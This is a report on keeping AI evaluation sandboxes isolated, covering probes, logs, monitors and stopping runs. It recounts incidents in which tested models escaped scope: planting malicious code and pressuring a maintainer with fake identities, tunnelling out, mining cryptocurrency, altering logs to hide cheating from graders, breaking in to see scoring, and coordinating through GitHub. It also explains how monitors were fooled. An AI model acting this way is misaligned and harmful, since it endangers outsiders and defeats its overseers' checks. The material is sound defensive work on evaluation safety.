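The calculation applies to a model of the network, and the running network may behave differently, so several of the faults described earlier could pass this check. If a Kubernetes cluster's plugin ignores network policies, a tool that reads the policies and assumes they are enforced will report that the cluster is closed. A tool could make the same mistake about an Azure subnet that is marked private but whose machines still have their hidden public addresses. Reading forwarding tables from live devices avoids some of these errors, but the tool must still assume that each device follows its table.

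Most modelling errors in Batfish came from behavior that manufacturers hadn't documented, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to an undefined filter. Brown and colleagues look for such cases by building small networks with real router software and comparing their behavior with Batfish's predictions. They can also compare the predictions with results from a customer's live network, including real attempts to reach other machines. This doesn't guarantee that the model is right, but they say it has greatly reduced errors.

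Firewalls that keep a state table are harder to model. Course slides from the University of Washington call the analysis a "solved problem" only for networks without such firewalls. Batfish handles replies by first working out which connections a firewall could record, then running the analysis in the opposite direction.

A tool may also leave out part of the network. Amazon's Reachability Analyzer can check whether a virtual machine has a path to an internet gateway, but AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* lists several limits:

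- It considers only IPv4 addresses, so a machine with an open IPv6 route could appear closed.
- It doesn't support lists of domain names in Amazon's network firewall.
- If several paths are open, it shows only the shortest. After closing that path, the customer has to run the analysis again to look for others.

Tiros has a similar limit. *Debugging network reachability with blocked paths* says the tool will find any path that exists, but only for the Amazon networking features it supports.

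Indirect routes are a more serious problem. In July 2026, packets from OpenAI's sandboxes stopped at the package service, which then sent new packets. A tool that correctly checked whether the sandboxes' packets could reach the internet would have found that they could not.

An operator can make the model stricter by assuming that a sandbox can reach whatever its permitted services can reach. Tiros already has a similar rule for remote logins, which counts one machine as reachable from another if a chain of logins could connect them. Applying this assumption to every service in an ordinary company would raise many false alarms, since most services don't relay requests. But a closed cluster has a short allowlist, so someone could realistically review each result.

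The operator also has to specify what should be unreachable, and even a simple statement can be ambiguous. Brown and colleagues point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B" could mean every machine in each set or only some. For a closed cluster, the safest check is whether any sandbox can reach any outside address by any protocol. The operator can then remove the approved exceptions from the results.

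### Trying real connections

A connectivity probe tests the running network, so it can find faults that are missing from a model of the network. But the probe has to be subject to the same network rules as the real workload, and those rules can depend on a pod's namespace, labels, subnet, host and cloud identity. The operator should therefore start the probe with the same launcher, template, container image and service account as the evaluation.

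The operator needs to run the probe from each kind of pod in the test, including the targets. In the earlier Kubernetes example, a probe labelled as a sandbox would have been blocked and would have missed the open target pod. If the operator had then corrected the policy to name both labels, a probe with neither label would still have reached the internet, although both real pods were closed.

The result of an isolation check on one platform may not apply to another. The network protections that METR's Hawk platform always applies on Kubernetes don't carry over when the same task runs in Docker or with another sandbox provider. METR tells users of other providers to verify the isolation before relying on it.

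A basic probe could make these attempts:

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Correct result | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page from a permitted destination | Succeeds | A broken probe, or a network that blocks too much |
| Contact an outside test server by name | Fails | A missing block, or a name rule that is too broad |
| Contact the same server by its IPv4 address | Fails | An open network that seemed closed because name lookups failed |
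| Contact it by its IPv6 address | Fails | Firewall rules that cover only IPv4 |
| Repeat on other ports, over TCP and UDP | Fails | An exception for one port or protocol |
| Look up a new name in a domain the operator owns | The domain's name server receives no query | An internal name server that passes queries outside |
| Contact the cloud's metadata addresses | Fails | Access to cloud credentials |
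| Contact the credential store and another test's sandbox | Fails | An open route inside the network |

The container image affects the probe's result because some programs ignore proxy settings. So the probe should contact the permitted destination the same way the real workload does, and try each forbidden destination both with and without the proxy.

The outside test server should belong to the operator, so the probe doesn't send unexpected traffic to a stranger. The operator can also read the server's records, which may show that a packet arrived even if the reply didn't get back.

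For each attempt, the probe should send a new random code and check for a matching one in return. An accepted connection isn't enough evidence that the probe reached the test server, since the connection may have stopped at a relay like Hawk's. A proxy may also return an error page when it refuses a request, and a badly written script could count this as a reply from the test server.

An answer to a name lookup may be only a placeholder, like those Hawk supplies, so the operator has to check whether the name server responsible for the test domain recorded the query.

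An operator should run a probe from every service that sandboxes are allowed to contact, using the service's own identity. In July, a probe inside OpenAI's research sandboxes would probably have found the direct route closed. It would have been more useful to probe from the machine that ran the package service, because agents used that service to reach a bug tracker, and it could probably have reached a test server too.

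Probes are much better at finding a completely open network than a narrow gap. If a forgotten exception opens a block of 65,536 of the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, a probe that tries 100 random addresses has about a 0.15 per cent chance of finding it. Configuration analysis would find it immediately, as long as its model of the network included the exception.

### Distinguishing a block from a broken probe

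A probe that crashes or has the wrong settings will fail to reach blocked destinations, just as a working probe would on a closed network. Trying a permitted destination as a control distinguishes these cases, because only the working probe should connect.

| Permitted destination | Forbidden destinations | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | None reached | The network is closed on the paths tested |
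| Reached | At least one reached | The network has a gap |
| Not reached | None reached | The probe or the network is broken, so the test shows nothing about the block |
| Not reached | At least one reached | The network has a gap and also blocks something the job needs |

This control doesn't show that the outside test server is working. If that server goes down, every sandbox will appear closed. The operator therefore needs a second control, in which a machine that is supposed to have internet access sends the same requests at about the same time. If the second control fails, the operator should treat the result as unknown. The machine also needs an IPv6 connection, or the IPv6 test will have no control.

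### Before a run and during it

The best time for the first probe is after the whole environment has started but before the model gives its first command. The launcher can start the pods, wait for the network rules to take effect and run the probe from each pod. It should let the model begin only if both controls succeed and every forbidden attempt fails. Any other outcome, including a missing result, should stop the run.

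An automatic gate has an advantage over a warning, which a person with a deadline might dismiss or put off investigating. Irregular's chief executive blamed the company's open connection partly on time pressure. Overriding the gate should therefore require a recorded decision by someone other than the person who wants to override it.

The harness can usually run the probe and collect the results without opening the network, as on Hawk. It should delete the probe afterwards, since the probe lists sensitive addresses that a model could use.

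The probes add little delay. If each probe takes 15 seconds and a company runs 10,000 simulations, the probes use about 42 hours of sandbox time in total. But the simulations run in parallel, so each one starts only 15 seconds later.

The gate can't show whether the network was open before the probe ran. To find out, an operator can start a separate pod that immediately tries to connect to the test server and hold the connection open. If it connects, the pod started before its policy took effect. If the connection stays open after the policy takes effect, the network plugin doesn't cut existing connections when it applies a new rule. The operator should repeat this test whenever the plugin or the launcher changes.

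A network can also open after the run has started, so the operator has to repeat the main probe. Suppose the probe runs every *T* minutes, and a lasting gap appears at a random moment on a path the probe covers. The next probe then comes between zero and *T* minutes later, or *T*/2 on average. If the gap lasts only *d* minutes, and *d* is less than *T*, the chance that a probe runs while it is open is *d*/*T*.

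| Time between probes | Average delay in finding a lasting gap | Longest delay | Chance of catching a single 10-minute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 100% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 17% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 0.7% |

Probes on a fixed timetable can miss the same gap repeatedly. If a maintenance job opens the network from 2:00 to 2:10 every night, an hourly probe at half past will never find it. A probe at a random moment within each hour has a one-in-six chance of finding the gap each night, and a 99.6 per cent chance of finding it at least once over 30 nights. Randomizing the probe times increases the average delay in detecting a lasting gap only from 30 to 35 minutes.

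The probe's frequency should depend on how quickly a model could use a gap. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents ran a web search through their own proxy on an outside platform 50 minutes after writing their first file there. A simple probe would have missed their indirect route, but their speed suggests that daily checks are too infrequent.

Configuration analysis has the same problem when it works from periodic snapshots, as Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown acknowledge. Kazemian, Chang and colleagues later developed NetPlumber, which checks each rule change as it happens, and tested it on networks including Google's and Stanford's. An operator could likewise probe the network after every rule change, and keep the scheduled probes to catch changes made outside the usual system.

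During a run, the repeated probe should be in a separate pod with the same settings as the model's sandbox, because a model with administrator rights in its sandbox could alter the results of a probe there. The separate probe will find a fault in the shared rules, but the operator needs traffic records to find one that affects only the model's own sandbox.

### Opening a port on purpose

An operator can test these checks by deliberately creating a fault. Engineers at UnitedHealth Group, a US healthcare company, built a tool called ChaoSlingr to do this in their Amazon cloud. In the best-known experiment, the tool made an unauthorised change to a port. The engineers expected the firewall to detect and block the change immediately, and the company's security team to get a useful alert.

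Dicken and Rinehart (2020), in *Applied Security*, report that the firewall worked only about 60 per cent of the time. A configuration tool that the company had at no extra cost caught and blocked the change every time. The security team got an alert but couldn't tell which of the company's cloud accounts it came from. Rinehart, who led the project, said that tracing the address during a real incident could take from 30 minutes to three hours. The engineers solved this by adding the account's details to the alert.

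In slides from another talk, Rinehart (2020) describes a worse result, attributes the failure to one team's machines, where the security policy was out of sync, and says that the change triggered no alert. The two accounts may describe different trials. Neither gives the number of trials, so the 60 per cent is only a rough guide to how well that firewall worked. In both accounts, the engineers were wrong about their own controls and found this out without an attack.

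Optum, UnitedHealth's technology business, published the code for ChaoSlingr. Optum's *ChaoSlingr* says companies rarely test whether their preventive controls work, apart from one-off or annual exercises. Optum had stopped maintaining the public version by April 2019, but Rinehart says the company kept an internal one.

Dicken led similar work at Cardinal Health, another US healthcare company, where one aim was to stop fixed gaps from reopening. The team agrees on a standard for each security control, then writes scripts that continually check the company's systems against it. If compliance falls, the team records the problem in a register that another group uses to get risks fixed. These scripts mostly examine settings, so they miss the same problems as other configuration checks.

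To run such an experiment on an AI cluster, an operator could add a temporary rule allowing outbound connections to its own test server, in an evaluation environment with no model in it. The operator would then record whether the gate stopped the launch, how long the regular probe took to find the gap, and whether the alert identified the right cluster. The rule should expire automatically so that the connection doesn't stay open after the experiment.

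One successful trial isn't enough to show that the checks are reliable. If engineers plant 20 faults and the checks find them all, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the checks miss fewer than about 14 per cent of similar faults. The trials should also include different kinds of fault, such as an unfiltered IPv6 route, a mislabelled pod or a package service with too much access.

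### Current practice at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR

Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox's configuration before each evaluation. Its guidance doesn't specify how, so an organisation could meet the request by reading the settings, without testing any connections.

Anthropic also asks partners to have the model itself test the sandbox before a series of runs. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration, then tries to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. It may find routes that nobody thought to probe, as OpenAI's agents did. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a later attempt might succeed. Anthropic therefore recommends testing at length, since some evaluations involve thousands of runs.

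To protect outsiders, the escape test should take place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. But the second sandbox can hide the fault that caused the incidents in Irregular's tests. If the inner sandbox is open to the internet by mistake, the outer one will block the connection and the inner one will seem closed. A partner could avoid this by placing a test server between the two sandboxes. Someone would still need to run an ordinary probe, with no model involved, once the environment is in its final location.

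Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found "various sandboxing misconfigurations" that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. The company was still working on the misconfigurations at the end of August.

OpenAI says it is adding "automated probers" to check regularly that its controls work as intended. It is also building tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses across software, supporting services and infrastructure settings together. This wider search is a better response to the July incident than repeatedly trying a direct connection, which OpenAI's network was already blocking. Existing security teams are doing the first assessments while the company develops more automated testing. In its description of the probers, OpenAI doesn't say how often they run or that a failed probe would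 stop a job.

As of December 2026, METR's documentation for Hawk says the platform "does not yet run a pre-flight sandbox-escape probe", so users still have to read the generated policy themselves. In sandboxes whose traffic goes through Hawk's proxy, the usual list of permitted domains is empty and the real list is in a separate proxy policy. Someone who checked only the usual list could conclude that the sandbox had no outside access. Users could add their own probe through the harness.

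## Watching outbound traffic and stopping a run

A connectivity probe tests a network at particular moments and tries only the destinations on its list. To find out what a model did between probes, an operator needs records of real traffic, and needs them early enough to stop the run.

### What each record contains

| Record | What an operator can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
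| Connection log | Which address contacted which destination, when and on which port | The contents, and any further connection that the destination makes for the sandbox |
| Refused-connection log | Which forbidden destinations a machine tried to reach | Everything the rules allowed, including by mistake |
| Proxy request log | The site, path, type of request and result | Traffic that bypasses the proxy |
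| Traffic volume | How much data left, and when the amount changed | Small transfers, such as a stolen password |
| Host sensors | Which program opened a connection or gained new privileges | Machines without a sensor, and anything that an intruder with full control of the host hides |
| Transcript | The model's commands, their output and the model's stated reasons | What a program did after the model started it, unless the program printed it |

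Suppose a model writes and runs a script that uploads a file to an outside website. The transcript contains the script and the command that started it. The connection log gives the website's address and the time, the proxy log shows that the request was an upload, and the volume record gives the file's rough size. A host sensor can tie the connection to that script rather than to another program on the machine.

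Matching these records can be difficult. If 10,000 sandboxes share one public address and each opens an outside connection every ten minutes, the gateway handles about 17 connections a second. An investigator who can match times to within a one-second window has about 17 possible sources for a suspicious connection. If the clocks may be wrong by 30 seconds in either direction, there are about 1,000. If the log includes each sandbox's private address or job number, the investigator can identify the exact source.

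Traffic to permitted destinations needs more detailed records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that a list of allowed destinations would not have flagged the messages that OpenAI's agents left in the package service, because the service was on the list. A rule against writing to the service could have flagged them, but checking that rule requires recording the operation and its result as well as the destination. OpenAI now also checks its approved connections for unusual volume and signs of intrusion or data theft.

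The operator has to keep these records where the model can't edit them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.

*Airlock* (2026) proposes a stronger separation, in which a second virtual machine handles all of an agent's network and storage traffic. The hardware isolates both machines from the host, and the design preserves a record of the agent's operations even if an attacker takes over the second machine. In tests, network bandwidth fell by half or more. *Airlock* says this has little effect on typical agent tasks, but it could seriously slow jobs that move large datasets.

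### Why a missing rule also removes the alarm

The operator of a default-deny cluster has already listed every legitimate destination. A refused connection therefore means that a program tried to reach an unlisted destination, and a completed connection to one means that the block has failed. The operator can set an alert for either event without knowing anything about the destination or the reason for the connection. Such alerts would be much less useful on an office network, where people visit new websites all day.

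Some refused connections are harmless, since ordinary software checks for updates and contacts time servers. An operator can turn those features off in the container image, which leaves fewer refused connections to investigate.

However, if somebody leaves out the deny rule, the firewall doesn't block any connections. The table shows what happens when a sandbox contacts an unknown website.

| | Deny rule in place | Deny rule missing |
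|---|---|---|
| Result of the attempt | Refused | Succeeds |
| Refused-connection log | One entry | Empty |
| Alert on refusals | Goes off | Stays silent |
| Alert on completed connections that a separate copy of the allowlist doesn't include | Stays silent | Goes off |

An empty log of refusals can therefore come from a model that attempted no forbidden connections or from a completely open network. The alert in the last row distinguishes the two cases, but only if its copy of the allowlist is independent of the firewall's rules. If the alert takes its list from the firewall, a mistaken rule that allows everything will make every destination count as approved.

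The operator must also log the connections that the firewall allows. An operator who logs only refusals to save space will have nothing to compare with the list. Scheduled probes that attempt forbidden connections provide another check. Each attempt should add an entry to the log of refusals, and if an entry is missing, either the block or the logging has failed.

Anthropic said in July that it and Irregular could both have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Because the tests were supposed to be closed, a search for completed outside connections would probably have found the fault, as long as the logs covered the machines that were online.

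### The firewall alerts at Alibaba

In one case, network alerts were the first sign that a model was misbehaving. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's open-source agent model ROME, describes how the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the servers training the model. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining.

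The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured outbound rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with system records and records of individual training episodes. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code, and the model's logs contained the commands that had caused it.

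The model had opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel is an outgoing connection through which someone outside can send commands back in, so inbound rules don't stop it. The model had also used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and neither action was part of its tasks.

The timing alone would be weak evidence, because a busy training cluster runs code almost constantly. The commands in the model's logs are much stronger evidence. They were presumably there all along, but nobody had a reason to read those particular episodes until they had the times from the firewall.

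According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, an automatic check of the model's tool calls could have flagged the tunnel only if the model had used a tool that records the destination. The check would have missed a tunnel opened inside a general shell command. A firewall outside the machine can log the connection in both cases.

Alibaba's team responded by changing how it trained the model. It collected logs from the whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups: security, staying within set limits, and trustworthiness. It then built tasks with hidden risks, such as a coding job that the model could finish more easily by altering protected system files. It also produced example solutions that avoided those risks for later training.

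In its account of the incident, *Let It Flow* mentions no change to the network. Elsewhere, it describes a sandbox system in which a proxy enforces outbound rules for each sandbox, but it doesn't say whether those rules existed when the model opened the tunnel. The model used the tunnel, so any rules on that machine failed to block it. Training may make such attempts rarer, but an outbound block would also have covered those that remained.

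### Anthropic's test of its own monitors

In September, Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents in Irregular's tests. The most relevant are live monitors it built in August to detect a model aggressively probing its sandbox, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. Anthropic says they catch this behavior reliably, but it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. It also built them in response to these incidents, so catching the same incidents is weaker evidence than catching new ones would be.

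Anthropic published more detail about three other systems. Its cyber classifiers block prohibited hacking by customers. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, reviews each action and can deny it without stopping the model. The offline monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 and a second filter to review transcripts afterwards.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
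| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Incident flagged, no share given |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Nothing flagged |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

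Removing the reasoning from the transcript doesn't always help. The monitor flagged the internal research model only because that model's reasoning eventually described the harm. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, possibly because the rest of the transcript didn't make the harm clear. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, though this would produce more false alarms.

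Network records avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model's account. A gateway log would have listed connections to public addresses, whatever Mythos 5 wrote about a simulation. A similar log for the research model would have included the about 9,000 outside targets it scanned, even if the transcript left some doubt about the harm.

A model's arguments have no effect on a packet filter, but the model can send its traffic through a permitted service, and the log then lists only that service. A monitor that receives both the transcript and a list of completed outside connections should therefore be harder to mislead than one that receives only one of them.

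The model may also behave better if it sees the network evidence. When Anthropic reran part of the incident with an added line stating that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded its package by the original route. In 22 per cent of the reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. A harness could add a line like this whenever a connection leaves the network.

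Reminding the model of the task's limits is still a poor substitute for ending the run. In another experiment, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the latest text in its context, but only 40 per cent when the reminder was three turns old.

### False alarms in hacking tests

Irregular has found that most existing monitors also flag the attacks that a hacking test requires. Anthropic's cyber classifiers are an extreme example. In all three incidents, they would have reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), while the model was still reading its instructions. A single flagged turn ends the session, so these classifiers would stop many hacking tests before they began.

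False alarms become more likely as runs get longer. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless turn in 1,000, and the errors are independent, a run of 2,000 turns has about an 86 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about five harmless turns in a million.

Each alert also takes up somebody's time. Suppose a company runs 10,000 simulations in 72 hours, the most that Irregular usually has for a set of tests, and each false alarm takes one person 30 minutes to resolve:

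| Harmless runs that raise an alarm | False alarms | Staff time | People needed around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50 hours | 1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 hours | 7 |
| 86% | 8,600 | 4,300 hours | 60 |

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found a related problem in its checks for flawed training tasks. Staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

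In a closed test, alerts based on destination avoid most of these false alarms. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of each exercise. The monitor should compare addresses as well as names, because Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's.

### Who can stop a run

Anthropic's live classifier blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts someone, without waiting for a person to step in. Anthropic modified the classifier for reinforcement learning to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Anthropic also asks outside testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout a run, and to end the exercise and alert a person if the model goes outside its scope.

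OpenAI's process depends more on people. Its monitors read models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. They can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

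Under this process, uncertainty is a reason to stop a run. In June, on-call staff knew that agents were misusing the package service and still advised that the run could continue. The new process had gaps when OpenAI described it in August. The company was still building software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page, and a tool to stop every run of a given type at once. It was also clarifying who decides when to pause, isolate or restart a system.

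Sometimes the model tries to stop a run before anyone else does. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task. According to Anthropic, a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run and also broke into an outside system. The session ended only when its token budget ran out. Testers should therefore check that the abort command works before a run, and a failed attempt to abort should alert someone.

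Ending a run also doesn't remove what the model has left behind. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods that its models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. At Hugging Face, a script that the agents had installed checked for new commands every five seconds, so it could have kept running after the agents stopped.

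The safest order is probably to cut the run's outside connections, save its records and storage, and then stop the model. Responders can then look for accounts, credentials and programs that the model created.

### How much can happen in an hour

The total delay before a run stops has four parts:

D = t<sub>detect</sub> + t<sub>notify</sub> + t<sub>decide</sub> + t<sub>stop</sub>

OpenAI's goals cover the middle two and allow 30 minutes for each, so an hour could pass between the monitor detecting a problem and anyone starting to shut down the run. An hour is realistic, since the UK's AI Security Institute ended its runs within an hour of an alert about unusual data transfers, according to its *Incident Report*. OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping its runs on 19 July.

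The most closely studied Opus 4.7 run shows what an hour could mean. It contained 2,074 actions, and Anthropic says the incident runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At a steady pace, that is between 61 and 207 actions an hour. Suppose an alert had gone off at action 1,816, when the model found the real company:

| What the model did next | Actions after the alert | Time at the faster pace | Time at the slower pace |
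|---|---|---|---|
| Finished downloading all users' email addresses | 45 | 13 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Deleted a user's account | 96 | 28 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Began to lose access to the site | 144 | 42 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |

The model would have had the addresses within the hour even at the slower pace. At the faster pace, it would have done all the damage by then and begun to lose access.

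If an alert had come at the first outside connection in the Mythos 5 run, an hour would have been enough time to stop the run before the model published its malicious package. The model reached the internet at action 30 and published the package around action 1,395, a gap of 7 to 25 hours by the same method. An alert at publication would have come much too late, because the package ran on 15 outside systems and PyPI removed it in less than an hour.

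OpenAI's agents could work even faster. On 11 July, they uploaded a crafted file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, received confidential data three minutes later, and had shared live credentials on their message board by 05:04. This took 29 minutes, so a notification that met OpenAI's goal could still have arrived after the agents had shared the credentials.

An automatic rule could cut off a sandbox within seconds of its first completed connection to an unlisted destination. At 10 megabits per second, a sandbox can send 4.5 gigabytes in an hour but only 12.5 megabytes in ten seconds. Ten seconds is still enough time to send a password, so the rule can't replace a working block. A false alarm would interrupt one sandbox. If the operator can pause and resume it, the run might lose only the half hour somebody spends checking the alert.

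## When a test is given internet access on purpose

An alert on every completed outside connection works only if the test is supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some testers give a model internet access on purpose, so they have to judge each connection by what the model does with it. In July 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that a model in one of its tests with internet access had tried to plant malicious code in a real software project.

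### The case for a connection

Irregular argues that some hacking tests are less realistic without internet access, because real attackers use the internet. Developers run these tests before release to find out how much a model could help a criminal. A criminal's model could go online to download attack tools, read about newly discovered flaws and search for leaked passwords. If the model can't do these things in the test, it may score below its real ability, and the developer may release it with too few safeguards.

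The argument is reasonable, but Irregular gives no figures for how much scores fall without a connection. A connection can also make a test less accurate. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* says that many of the hacking benchmarks models haven't yet mastered rely on documented vulnerabilities and public write-ups. A connected model might look up the answer instead of working it out. OpenAI's agents went further and broke into Hugging Face to find out how their test was scored.

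Irregular and Anthropic hold fairly similar positions. Irregular defends only "controlled" access, and Anthropic allows exceptions to its default of no internet access. They differ mainly on what a tester must show before getting access. Before Anthropic agrees to connect an unreleased model, it works with the tester to determine whether the tester can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope.

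Matthew Mittelsteadt, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during testing is a matter of "basic control measures". That is a fair criticism of a test that was meant to run without internet access, but it doesn't establish which tests should run that way.

### AISI's test in July

On 25 July, AISI began testing to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking tests, with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs. According to OpenAI, the models had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt identified the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but gave no rules for using the internet.

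AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both steps were standard in its hacking tests. The models ran in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems.

In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned:

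| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are a poor measure of how often each model misbehaves, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

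In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

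One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left publicly visible. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's systems, but the open connection let them pass messages to each other through GitHub, much as OpenAI's agents had done through the package service.

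GPT-5.6 Sol also used an outbound connection to open a way into its test environment, through a public tunnelling service that made a server there reachable from the internet. The server held code for attacking software on the range. The plan failed, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

AISI found no real-world harm. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox.

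The models were trying to complete the challenge, and mistakes in the test made this harder. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI also says it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

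AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, and it says all its other evaluations already had them. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is checking old tests for similar behavior and by early August had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing nearly 4 million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

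### Three days compared with seven months

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code submission. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The developers whose models ran in Irregular's accidentally connected tests took much longer to learn of their incidents.

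| Test | Unsanctioned activity | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, connected on purpose | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days |
| Meta's model at Irregular | Early July | By 5 August | Up to about a month |
| Google's model at Irregular | May | Late July | 2 to 3 months |
| Anthropic's earliest incident at Irregular | January | August | About 7 months |

This comparison is weak evidence that testers watch a connection more closely when they know it is open, though they may well do so. AISI caught its incident through general security monitoring, not monitoring built for the test. The agent triggered the alert by using Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions. If the agent had used only ordinary web traffic, which the test allowed, AISI might have taken much longer to notice.

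The misbehavior was also far easier to find than Irregular's incidents, which were far too rare to catch by reading a random sample of runs. A reviewer who read 30 of AISI's 122 runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one of the ten that contained misbehavior.

The delays aren't quite comparable either, because at Irregular somebody also had to discover that the network was open, whereas AISI had opened its own. The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually found. If AISI's search of old transcripts turns up an incident from last year, its record will look much worse.

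### Substitutes for a live connection

An attacker uses the internet both to get information and to act on other people's systems. Testers can replace the first use fairly easily.

| Substitute | What the model can still do | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Local package mirror | Install the tools that somebody has copied | Tools that nobody expected it to need |
| Saved web pages | Read documentation and published research | Recent information and interactive sites |
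| Proxy that allows only downloads | Read current pages and fetch new tools | Accounts, uploads and messages |
| Simulated websites and people | Register accounts, publish code and send messages | Realistic responses, unless the tester puts in a lot of work |
| A second model that invents the results of every command | Attempt almost anything | Evidence that an attack would work on real software |

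A download-only proxy would probably have met AISI's need for tools and blocked most of the 19 actions, because submitting code, creating accounts and messaging people all involve sending data. But it would not have given the models the same freedom as a human attacker, which was AISI's other aim.

Anthropic has used the last substitute in the table. It deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in scenarios based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. A second language model wrote the result of each command. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies, so no real outsider was at risk. Simulation is a good way to study whether a model is willing to attack, but not whether it is able to, because the second model only predicts what real software would do. The tested model may also realise that its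 surroundings are fake.

To measure a model's ability, a tester needs real software but not necessarily internet access. FrontierCyber tests models against real mobile devices, databases and networks with their normal defences and no planted vulnerabilities. A tester could put its own copies of many such systems on a closed network.

Deception of real people is the hardest thing to simulate, because a model playing a software maintainer may be much easier or harder to fool than a person. A live connection doesn't solve this. Strangers on GitHub haven't agreed to take part in an experiment, so testers would need volunteers.

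The main drawbacks of blocking the internet are that researchers spend more time preparing tests and can't use current information. They can limit these drawbacks by running every task on a closed network first, then repeating with internet access only those that failed because something from the web was missing. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed for that reason, people could probably watch all 50 repeat runs live.

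### What Anthropic requires of testing partners

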